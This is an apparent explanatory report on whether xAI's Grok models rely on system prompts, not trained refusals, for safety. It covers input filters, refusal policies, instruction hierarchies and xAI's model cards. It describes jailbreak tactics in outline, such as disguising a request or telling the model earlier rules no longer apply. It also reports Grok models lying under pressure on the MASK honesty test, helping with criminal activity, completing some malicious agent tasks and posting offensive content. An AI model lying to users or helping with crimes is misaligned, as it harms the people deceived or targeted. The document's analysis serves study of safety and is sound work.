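# Grok's permissive training and the safety work left to its prompts

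## Grok, its training and the argument about its prompts

Grok is a family of large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it a small piece at a time) and the chat assistant that runs on them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, announced the first version in November 2023. People use Grok on its own website and apps and on the social network X, and businesses use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Gizmodo, 2026). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). The company's website already uses the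 newest name, but its 2025 safety documents use xAI, which is still the most convenient name for the whole period.

Critics of xAI argue that it wanted a less restrictive assistant than its rivals offer, that Grok therefore never learned to refuse harmful requests very firmly, and that written instructions added after training now do much of the safety work. Whether that is right may depend on the version of Grok, so the dates matter:

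- Grok 4: 9 July 2025
- Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version: 19 September 2025
- Grok 4.1: 17 November 2025, with Grok 4.1 Fast two days later
- Grok 4.20: 17 February 2026, as a beta
- Grok 4.5: 8 July 2026
- Grok 4.6: 12 August 2026
- Grok 4.7: 21 September 2026

Most of these dates come from the company's own list of announcements, SpaceXSI (2026), but two are less certain. Grok 4.20 is not on the list, so its date comes from an unsigned web article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. The list dates Grok 4.5 to 16 July, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on the 8th. In early November 2026 the list showed no text model after Grok 4.7, and none seems to have come out by early December.

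### How an assistant gets its habits

A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pre-training, a program runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, has it predict each next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct fragment a little more probable. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal about chemistry, law and other subjects, but it only continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. It has no settled habit of helping people or turning them away. Companies often reuse a base model across several releases, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, but Grok 4.7 got a new one.

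Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models write example conversations, and the program adjusts the weights until the model's replies resemble the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own replies, which are scored, and the program makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can come from human raters, an automatic check (such as whether code runs) or another model that grades replies against a rule. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its published report on that model's training, abilities and safety tests, lists all of these. xAI was still using both stages a year later, when its announcement of Grok 4.6, which Webull carried in part, mentioned "the SFT and RL stages".

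Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline. In fine-tuning, it might consist of a few thousand dangerous requests, each followed by a short refusal. In reinforcement learning, it might be a reward for declining to help with a bomb and a penalty for declining to help with chemistry homework. The penalty matters because a model that learns only from refusals starts to refuse harmless requests too, which is known as over-refusal. Every lab has to trade off over-refusal against helping with dangerous requests. It also has to choose how much refusal training to do, including how many kinds of harm, languages and ways of disguising a request to cover.

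Once training ends, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Everything else that shapes a reply has to come from the text in front of the model. One can write the chance of a given reply as

P(reply | weights, system prompt, conversation)

where the system prompt is text that the developer or a business customer places ahead of the conversation to instruct the model. To say that a behaviour is "in the weights" is to say that it persists when the system prompt is empty. This is a matter of degree, since training only shifts probabilities. A model might decline 95 of 100 dangerous requests with nothing in front of it, or 50.

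Training and prompts are harder to separate as sources of behaviour than the formula suggests. A model learns to obey system prompts in post-training; a base model would treat the prompt as more text to continue. So an instruction to refuse works only because the model has already learned to follow instructions, and xAI credits the effect of its own prompt to Grok 4's "strong reasoning and instruction-following capabilities". The model may not, however, have learned to refuse without being told.

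### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can build a safeguard against misuse into a model's weights through refusal training. Changing that safeguard later requires more training, a new round of tests and a new release.

The developer can also write the rule into the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok 4. The model's refusal policy, the written rule on which requests it should decline, covers requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others. The passage of the system prompt that contains this policy is best called the safety prompt. A developer can edit such a passage in minutes. Outsiders can also easily inspect it, at least in the consumer products, because SpaceXAI keeps those prompts in a public repository on GitHub.

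Grok's input filter is a separate model that reads each request and blocks certain kinds before Grok answers. For Grok 4, the kinds xAI names include requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

Suppose a user asks Grok 4 for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent to use in a crowded railway station. The input filter checks the request first. Because the request concerns a chemical weapon, the filter should reject it before Grok can answer.

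Without the filter, the request reaches Grok after a system prompt that contains the refusal policy. The user has announced a plan to kill people, which the policy clearly covers. xAI found that when Grok 4 has the policy in its prompt, it works through the policy explicitly in its reasoning before replying, so it should refuse this request.

If the policy is deleted too, the only safeguard left is whatever refusal training put into the weights. If that training was thorough, the model still declines. If it was limited, the model may decline this version because the railway station makes it so blatant, but answer when the user leaves the station out or wraps the question in a story. If there was no refusal training at all, the model tries to be useful, because that is what the rest of post-training rewarded.

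If xAI instead kept the filter and the policy and removed only the refusal training, this user would probably still get nothing. The remaining safeguards could fail if a user disguised a request to get it past the filter and then persuaded the model to ignore the policy, for example by claiming that the rules above no longer apply. Developers try to prevent this through training that also changes the model's weights. They teach the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict, so that the developer's rule overrides the user's claim.

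Hacking requests face fewer safeguards than some others. xAI judged its refusal policy to be enough for them because it considered models still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. Whether Grok refuses to write break-in code therefore depends only on its prompt and its weights.

xAI tested Grok 4 on thousands of requests with plainly criminal intent, in six languages, and had another model judge the replies. The answer rate, the share of requests that Grok answered when it should have refused, was 0.00 for both the API and the web version. But xAI tested the products as sold, with all their safeguards in place, so it is hard to tell from outside which safeguards produced the refusals. A product could score 0.00 with excellent refusal training and a prompt that added nothing, or with almost no refusal training and a very good prompt.

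### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the critics' case is this:

1. xAI wants a less restrictive assistant.
2. That aim left refusals weakly trained.
3. Prompts therefore carry much of the safety load.
4. A safeguard in a prompt is less dependable than one in the weights.

If all four premises are true, Grok is less safe than it would be with firmer refusal training, and xAI's own product aims are the reason. The premise about dependability matters far more than the premise that xAI wanted a less restrictive assistant. That wish only explains xAI's motive, and Grok's refusals could be weak without it. But if a rule in a prompt holds as well as a rule in the weights, relying on prompts has no obvious drawback, and the rest of the argument explains xAI's choice without showing that it made Grok less safe.

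The evidence for what xAI wants is mostly what the company and Musk say and which requests its policy tells Grok to refuse. Axios reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, but this is weak evidence that xAI wants a permissive model, because a model can state unwelcome facts and still decline to help with a nerve agent. xAI's model card uses "truth-seeking" when it discusses political bias, separately from the pages on crime and weapons. Better evidence comes from the 2023 announcement, which describes Grok as "intended to answer almost anything", and from the policy's focus on clear intent, which xAI defends by noting how hard it is to tell malice from curiosity. A finding that Grok declines borderline requests about as often as its rivals do would count against the premise.

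The claim about weak training combines a claim about strength with one about cause. The best evidence for strength would be the model's answer rate with an empty system prompt and no filter. The higher the rate, the stronger the critics' case. Published accounts of training are weaker evidence. The Grok 4 card mentions "our safety training" in passing but never describes it, so the programme could be large or token.

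Even testing Grok without its safety prompt could mislead. If xAI included that prompt in its refusal training, the model may have learned to refuse when the prompt is present, and would refuse less without it. Its refusals would then be well trained but dependent on the prompt. A critic could fairly answer that the danger is the same, but it would be wrong to call the model "weakly trained".

SpaceXSI says that LatchBio, an outside evaluator, found Grok 4.6 better than any other frontier system at detecting and refusing dangerous biology requests. Deutscher reports that the company also claims record scores for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, a similar test for cybersecurity. These results would be evidence against weak training in the 2026 models if the refusals came from the model itself, but little evidence if a filter or a safety prompt produced them. They also cannot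 settle whether Grok 4, which came out a year earlier, was weakly trained.

The cause is harder to establish. Internal documents or staff testimony would help. So would a pattern across versions in which over-refusal falls while the bare model's answer rate rises, as one would expect if xAI had traded one for the other. Haste is another explanation to rule out. When Grok 4 came out, Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described xAI as in an accelerating race with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and a company in a hurry might skimp on refusal training whatever it thought about restrictive assistants.

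In principle, one could measure how much Grok's safety depends on the prompt by running the same dangerous requests with and without it and comparing the answer rates. If a model answers 40 in 100 without the prompt and 1 in 100 with it (invented figures), the prompt is stopping 39 requests that the model would otherwise have answered. If the rates are 3 and 1, the model refuses nearly all of the requests without the prompt, which is only a secondary safeguard. xAI states that including the policy "greatly reduces" the rate at which Grok 4 answers harmful requests. That supports the critics, but the size of the effect is unclear without the rate before the policy was added. For biological and chemical weapons, filters may also block some requests, so the prompt's importance could differ from one kind of harm to another.

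A rule can be dependable in the sense that it resists attack, so a determined user can't talk the model out of it, or in the sense that it is stable, so it is still there next month after several employees have edited the prompt. Incidents in which a small edit changed Grok's behaviour overnight would support the critics on stability, but they are not evidence about resistance to attack. Testing that resistance means comparing how often jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a safeguard, succeed against a rule in the prompt and against the same rule trained into the weights. Showing that prompts sometimes fail isn't enough, because trained refusals give way to jailbreaks too. xAI reports that a warning about jailbreaks, placed in the prompt, greatly reduced their success against Grok 4, which counts in the prompt's favour. The cleanest experiment would train the policy into one copy of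 a model, write it into the prompt of another copy, and attack both in the same way. Outsiders cannot do that with Grok 4, because they cannot retrain it.

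## Does a less restrictive assistant need weaker refusal training?

According to the critics' second premise, xAI's wish for a less restrictive assistant left Grok's refusals weakly trained. That step looks shorter than it is, because people use "permissive" for at least four different things:

- The developer forbids few kinds of request.
- The model often answers requests that the developer has forbidden.
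- The model will state conclusions that many people dislike.
- The model is rude or provocative.

A developer can forbid very little, or give its model unpopular opinions and bad manners, and still train it to refuse firmly whatever remains forbidden. It would be a sign of weak refusal training only if the model did not reliably refuse those forbidden requests.

Grok's vulgar manner does not in itself require weaker refusal training, because a chatbot can swear at its users and still refuse to help them poison someone. xAI launched Grok as an edgy and occasionally vulgar chatbot, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026. They also obtained instructions in which xAI told Ani, an anime-style companion it released in 2025, to "shout expletives" when jealous.

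### What xAI means by "truth-seeking"

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He also wanted it to be "maximally truth-seeking", which Siddiqui and colleagues explain as a contrast with competitors he considered "woke". In July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI's more recent documents still use the term "truth-seeking". Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant", and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists two aims for the company's system prompts, "honesty and maximal truth-seeking" and few refusals of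 harmless requests.

None of these statements defines "truth-seeking." Judging by how Musk and xAI use the term, it mostly means that an assistant is willing to tell people what the evidence supports even when the answer is unpopular, especially if Musk thinks political correctness would stop a rival from giving it.

This is different from accuracy or honesty. A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60).

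A model's lack of restriction is also separate from its accuracy, since a model that answers every request may still be wrong half the time. For Grok 4.5, xAI separately reports unsupported claims in 0.98% of answers to factual questions, a bias rate of 20.4% on contentious issues, and compliance with 1.1% of the harmful requests in its general refusal test.

Two incidents from 2025 show the difference. Czopek reported that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler after xAI added the line about politically incorrect claims. The new instruction had made Grok more willing to offend people without making it more accurate. A few months earlier, Grok had blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump "spread misinformation", and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That restriction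 worked against truth-seeking but had nothing to do with refusing dangerous requests.

### Three requests, two lists

Suppose one developer has a short list of forbidden requests, covering serious crimes and little else, and another has a long list that also includes divisive politics and anything connected with poisons. Each can enforce its list weakly or firmly. Three users then ask:

- Which party's voters believe more false things?
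- Why are some organophosphates, the family of chemicals that includes both farm pesticides and nerve agents, so much more toxic than others?
- Will you write an email that tricks my neighbour into giving me her bank password?

The results would look roughly like this:

| Request | Short list, weak | Short list, firm | Long list, weak | Long list, firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Answers | Answers | Often answers | Declines |
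| Chemistry | Answers | Answers | Often answers | Declines |
| Stolen password | Often answers | Declines | Often answers | Declines |

A developer that wants a less restrictive assistant wants it to answer the political and chemistry questions. A model with a short list of things to refuse will answer them, however firmly the developer enforces the list. With weak enforcement, the only difference is that the model also writes the email to the neighbour, which hardly anyone at xAI can want Grok to do. So making an assistant less restrictive doesn't require weak refusal training. The table also shows why it is hard to judge a model from a few conversations, because someone who asks only about politics and chemistry can't tell a short list from a long one that the model often ignores.

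### Where xAI draws the line

xAI's stated policy is a short list with a condition attached: the user's bad intent has to be clear. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a model for programming, described much the same rule as Grok 4's, about severe, imminent harm to others. The tests of that rule covered twelve kinds of serious crime, among them sexual exploitation of children, terrorism, hacking, making weapons or hard drugs, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Adult content was not among them, though xAI let customers forbid it in their own instructions.

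The wording has since become broader. In April 2026, xAI described training Grok 4.20 to refuse requests that showed "a clear intent to violate the law", without refusing too many that were merely sensitive or controversial. In July, it described Grok 4.5's threshold for refusal as clear intent to cause severe harm or engage in criminal activity. Taken literally, both descriptions cover shoplifting, which the 2025 wording did not, though the change may just be loose drafting. Musk drew a similar line for images in early 2026, when he said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state, as Siddiqui and colleagues report.

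By this standard, Grok should refuse the email to the neighbour and answer the other two questions. But the chemistry question shows a weakness in any rule about intent. Someone planning a poisoning can leave out the plan, and even a model with perfect refusal training will then follow the rule and answer. That is a fault in the policy, and more training on the same policy would not fix it. The input filters partly make up for this by blocking technical questions about chemical and biological weapons whatever the user's apparent purpose, so Grok's restrictions on those subjects are broader than the written policy suggests.

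There is a better argument that xAI's aim leads to weak refusals. A developer that forbids everything about nerve agents can teach the model to recognise the topic, but one that forbids only requests with clear intent to cause harm has to teach it to treat almost identical questions differently. Because all replies come from the same weights, each training example in which the model helpfully answers an alarming question may make it slightly more willing to answer a similar question that is forbidden. The developer would then need more examples of refusals to offset this effect. If so, a permissive policy takes more refusal training than a cautious one to become equally reliable, and a company that chose such a policy without doing the extra training would end up with weak refusals.

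xAI's own results suggest that a short list need not have this effect. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 answered almost none of several thousand forbidden requests in chat, for a rate of 0.00, or 0.01 when users added jailbreaks. Those figures show that a model with a short list can refuse very reliably, at least on xAI's own test. As with Grok 4, they leave open how much of the work the weights did, and they say nothing about how well the model handled the harmless questions close to the line.

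### The Grok Code Fast 1 result

The best evidence that xAI's permissive boundary had side effects is Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK, an honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues built at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

MASK has about 1,500 examples, each built around a statement that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The testers give the model a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where a falsehood would be useful. It might ask for a press release on behalf of a politician who boasts of having nearly ended poverty. Separately, they ask the model neutral questions about the same fact: three times directly, and twice more indirectly if the statement is a yes-or-no one. If its answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model works out which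 version of the statement each reply supports, and a program compares the results:

dishonesty rate = examples where the model contradicts its own consistent belief ÷ all examples

If the model says the poverty rate was 11% when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in the press release, MASK counts that as a lie. If it believes the rate was 3% and writes 3%, it is inaccurate but honest. MASK also doesn't count it as a lie if the model avoids giving a figure or refuses to write the press release. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

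The test never counts a refusal as a lie, so a model's willingness to follow instructions affects its score. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six types of prompt. One type has the model continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another asks for disinformation. A model that refuses such requests scores well, while one that complies appears dishonest, even though the user knows the text is false and it is meant to deceive the people who read it later.

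This fits xAI's explanation that the high rate "may be due in part to our safety training", which taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something on a list of prohibited activities. Misleading press releases are mostly not on the list, so the training would push the model towards writing them. xAI was not very worried, because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

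If the explanation is right, xAI's boundary did shape the weights, and it changed behaviour that few people would connect with refusals. Grok Code Fast 1 still seems to have refused forbidden requests almost perfectly in chat, despite its very high dishonesty rate. xAI reports an answer rate of 0.00 on those requests, with or without jailbreaks. The model did less well as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, and completed 17% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm test. All of these tests included the safety prompt, so the refusals may owe a lot to it.

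There are also reasons to doubt that the boundary explains most of the 71.9%. Grok 4 had much the same policy, yet xAI gives its dishonesty rate as 43% on a modified version of MASK, and Grok 4.20's as 27%. Something other than the policy must account for much of the gap between them and Grok Code Fast 1. xAI thinks better instruction-following may have helped Grok 4.20, which would make sense only if the model had some instruction or training that favoured honesty over the pressure to lie. And when Ren and colleagues averaged over all the models they tested, no single type of prompt produced an outsized share of the lies, so outright requests for falsehoods cannot explain all the lying in general. A breakdown by prompt type for Grok Code Fast 1 would help test xAI's theory, which implies that the model's extra lies are concentrated in the prompts a stricter model would refuse.

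The older Grok 2 had also done badly, lying in 63.0% of examples, the highest rate of the ten models that Ren and colleagues list. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%. By July 2026, xAI was reporting only 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but it had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. xAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the new grading.

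### What former staff say about the training

Reporting on xAI's data annotators gives more direct evidence of how the company's aims shaped training. Hundreds of these annotators, whom xAI calls AI tutors, label Grok's outputs to improve the model. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, to avoid teaching Grok to produce it, but that this had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. That spring, xAI had asked the annotators to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would be exposed to disturbing content.

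This account is fairly well sourced. The reporters spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously. They also obtained a copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving. Three people described the original instruction, and two described the change. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

The report shows that xAI changed what annotators worked on and that Grok's training changed accordingly. But most of the changes concern sexual images, audio and companions. Allowing adult material shortens the list of forbidden requests, and none of the annotators describes being told to let Grok help with bombs or hacking. The motive also seems to have had little to do with truth. Two of the sources said Musk wanted to make Grok more popular and championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking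 to it.

The episode exposed poor enforcement of something xAI forbids. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which does not rule out sexualised images of clothed children. Preventing sexualised images of children may be harder when a generator is allowed to undress adults, because it must then judge ages correctly every time. That supports the idea that a permissive policy needs more safety work. However, an image generator's safeguards can be separate from a language model's refusal training, so the images are weak evidence about Grok's text replies.

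Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that for most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Such a small team could still have trained Grok well on a short list of refusals, particularly if other engineers did much of the work. But it would have struggled to write and check the many borderline examples that a rule about intent seems to need. After the scandal over the images, xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

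Two other former employees made much more sweeping claims to The Verge in February 2026. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the company and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. If true, the second account would be the strongest evidence that Musk's aim weakened Grok's safeguards. But it rests on one unnamed person's reading of Musk's motives, and "zero safety" is an exaggeration if xAI's model cards are even roughly accurate about the refusal training and filters.

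Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", according to the headline of *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that he also said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Neither reply addresses the claim about censorship.

The most relevant witness is Devin Kim. He joined xAI's post-training team in 2024 and later led work on research tools for developing Grok, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him in September 2025 for pressing for safety measures, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders. In October, he told the New York City Council that he had warned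 that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss called safety work useless because "AI will kill us all anyway", and that the company pressured him to bypass safety features (Kang 2026, in *xAI Safety*, drawing on the local broadcaster PIX11).

Kim worked on refusal training, and he named the kinds of request that xAI says it forbids. But no court has tested his claims, and he is seeking damages. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, though its researchers published MASK more than a year before he took that job. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the lawsuit. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports that SpaceX testified to the New York City Council only after a subpoena. The company sent a senior government relations manager, who said she did not know about the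 firing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the manager was lying.

Kim's account also gives a different cause from the one the critics propose. According to Claims Journal, his lawsuit claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, flouted those directives. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he announced his departure in February 2026. If Kim is right, Grok's safeguards suffered because a senior manager thought safety work was pointless, which could have happened just as easily at a company that wanted a restrictive assistant. The former employee who spoke to The Verge instead blames Musk's dislike of censorship. The two accounts could both be partly right, but only the one given to The Verge supports the critics' claim about cause. Kim left before Grok 4 Fast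 came out, so his experience is relevant to Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 but can't show how xAI trained its 2026 models.

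## What xAI says it trains into Grok

xAI's own documents go further than Kim's account, running from February 2025 to August 2026. In that time, xAI went from barely mentioning refusal training to naming it as the first of Grok's safeguards. If its descriptions are accurate, the critics' claim about weak training is plausible for Grok 4 and harder to defend for the models that came after it. The descriptions are short, though, and a company can truthfully name a good method while applying it to very little data.

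This is how the model cards compare:

| Model | Date of card | Refusal training described | Stated role of the system prompt in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | None | Contains the refusal policy |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Examples of refusals, jailbreaks and an instruction hierarchy | Reminds the model of the policy |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Examples of refusals | Contains the refusal policy |
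| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Examples of replies to harmful and harmless requests | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Reasoning about the policy, then reinforcement learning | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with few details | Limits over-refusal, with special attention to weapons |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | As for Grok 4.5 | As for Grok 4.5 |

### From the February draft to the Grok 4 card

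In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft risk management framework, its plan for handling the most severe dangers. The company wrote, "We train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. Despite the present tense, "Grok" in the draft means future systems "not currently in development". The safeguards xAI was considering for them included refusal training, filters and circuit breakers, a technique that interrupts the activity inside a model that leads to dangerous output.

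xAI then released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such a card an industry-standard safety report and contrasted its absence with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. The card appeared six weeks later, on 20 August. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it was the company's first.

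xAI mentions safety training in the card without describing it, and its list of measures against misuse has only the refusal policy, the system prompt and the input filters. In the part on training, it says that supervised fine-tuning was for "specific capabilities" and does not mention examples of refusals.

Elsewhere in the card, xAI writes that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". This admission supports the critics more than the omission above does. xAI does not say which versions it means or how often they helped, but models with firm refusals in their weights would not have had this problem. The remedy xAI describes in most detail for Grok 4 is to write the policy into the prompt.

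The finished framework, which xAI (2025) published alongside the card, still lists training and filters as safeguards, but it lists system prompts instead of circuit breakers. On paper, a safeguard in the prompt had replaced one inside the model. However, xAI may never have tried circuit breakers on Grok, because the February list only named safeguards it might use.

Grok 4 may still have had some refusal training. xAI says in the same framework that its most basic safeguard is to "train and instruct" its public models to decline clearly criminal requests. Devin Kim, the former engineer who is suing the company, also worked on refusal training there during this period.

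### Examples of refusals, August to November 2025

Six days after the Grok 4 card, xAI gave a fuller account of how it had trained Grok Code Fast 1, its coding model. The training data included example conversations in which the model correctly refuses "overtly malicious requests" and common jailbreaks. xAI also taught the model an instruction hierarchy, with the safety policy at the top, the rest of the system prompt below it and the user's messages at the bottom. So if a business customer's prompt tells the model to answer everything and a user asks for ransomware, the model should follow the policy and refuse.

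During this training, xAI added a short reminder of the policy to the start of the prompt and found that it "reduces the amount of training required". By xAI's own account, then, a prompt can replace some training. xAI may still have trained the model until it refused reliably, and needed less training to do so. But the model may have learned to refuse only when the reminder is in the prompt.

The coding model's card implies that xAI had refusal data before 26 August. xAI probably started collecting it before finishing the Grok 4 card the previous week, so it could have had some in time for Grok 4, though neither card shows that it did.

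xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is a better reason not to read too much into the Grok 4 card. In the introduction, xAI says that it trained Grok 4 Fast on demonstrations of refusals. Yet its list of measures against misuse is nearly identical to the one for Grok 4 and again leaves training out. So does the part on training data. xAI evidently copied much of the text from earlier cards, because one passage calls the model "Grok 4 Code". If the company could omit refusal training from the list for a model that had it, the same omission for Grok 4 is weak evidence that Grok 4 had none.

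By November, xAI had moved safety training to the start of its account of misuse. That section of its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes demonstrations of "appropriate responses to both benign and harmful queries". A model needs both kinds of example to learn a rule that depends on intent. xAI now describes input filters as "an additional mitigation" and no longer lists the system prompt as a safeguard, though it still used its normal prompt in the tests. It also says it used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "for safety training", whereas the Grok 4 card had linked fine-tuning only to capabilities.

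Still, a trained behaviour can remain weak, as with Grok's honesty. For Grok 4, xAI relied on a system prompt instruction to be honest. It says it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, and that this reduced lying. But Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of the examples in the MASK honesty test when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may have worked as well as the instruction or better. Checking this would require Grok 4.1's figure from before its honesty training, which xAI does not give.

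xAI's stated rules are not always a guide to its practice, either. In the August framework, xAI set a limit for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate on MASK of less than one in two. Grok Code Fast 1, whose card came out six days later, was far over the limit, and Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 63% when it answered without reasoning. So when xAI says in a framework that it trains its models to refuse, that is better evidence of its intentions than of what it did to a particular model.

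### How Grok 4.20 learned the policy

xAI's most detailed description of refusal training concerns Grok 4.20. xAI says that it first fine-tuned the model on "rollouts that reason about the refusal policy". A rollout is a complete attempt by a model at a task, which here means its reasoning and its reply. xAI then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests "to improve the refusal boundary". It calls the fine-tuning "similar in spirit" to a method that Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024).

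The OpenAI method works like this:

1. The developer starts with a model that can reason but has had no safety training, and collects harmful and harmless requests.
2. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt and has the model reason about each request before replying.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developer throws out the poor ones.
4. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples but keeps the reasoning that refers to it. It then fine-tunes the model on these examples.
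5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests without the policy in its prompt. A grader that does have the policy rewards the replies that follow it.

A user might, for instance, ask for an email that tricks a neighbour into revealing her bank password. In step 2, the prompt includes a rule against fraud. The model might reason that the user wants to get the password by deceit, that this shows clear intent, and that it should decline. By step 4, the prompt no longer includes the rule, but the example still contains that reasoning, so the model has to draw the rule from its weights to reproduce it.

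In symbols, the developer first samples *r*, a piece of reasoning with its reply, from

P(r | old weights, policy, request)

and then, for each example that passes the grader, adjusts the weights to increase

P(r | new weights, request).

The policy is no longer part of what the model reads, so its influence has to come from the weights.

If xAI followed these steps, it trained Grok 4.20 to recall the policy approximately and to check requests against it routinely. Grok 4 did this with the policy in its prompt, but Grok 4.20 would do it without. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics describe, because it turns a safety prompt into training. Such training does not make a model immune to prompts, though. xAI found in its own audit that Grok 4.20 was more vulnerable than before to system prompts that encourage misuse.

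xAI does not say whether "similar in spirit" includes deleting the policy from the fine-tuning examples, the step that matters most here. If it left the text in, as it did with the reminder for Grok Code Fast 1, the model learned to reason about a policy it could read, and might do so less reliably without one. One reason to think xAI deleted the policy is that it lists no safety prompt among Grok 4.20's safeguards, and it would be odd to train a model to consult a policy and then release it without one. But the list may be incomplete, as some of the earlier ones were.

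It seems likely that xAI penalised needless refusals as well as harmful help during reinforcement learning. If so, this stage probably had the most influence on how Grok handles borderline requests. Guan and colleagues hid their model's reasoning from the grader at this stage so that the model would not learn to write reasoning that only looked good. xAI does not say whether it did the same.

xAI also used techniques similar to those in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) for "certain domains", which it does not name. That approach grades whether the reply itself would be dangerous, not just whether the user seems to mean harm. A model trained this way could explain in general terms why some organophosphates are more toxic than others but leave out anything that would help someone make a nerve agent. This would partly fix the weakness in xAI's rule about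 intent, because a poisoner who hides their plan would get no more information than a chemistry student.

xAI also seems to have widened its training against disguised requests. For Grok 4.1, it said that it had trained its input filters on a mix of synthetic and production data, and had used Grok to attack them in different ways. For Grok 4.20, it says nearly the same thing about the model itself. The coding model had already practised on common jailbreaks, so the idea was not new. But if a main Grok model now learned from attacks that xAI had earlier described only for the filter, more of the defence should be in its weights.

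### Grok 4.5 and its successors

The Grok 4.5 card is dated 14 July 2026, six days after Axios reported the launch. In the card, xAI attributes refusals to a "layered, defense-in-depth stack rather than any single filter". The stack starts with training, followed by system prompts and then filters that the company "may" add for subjects such as biological weapons.

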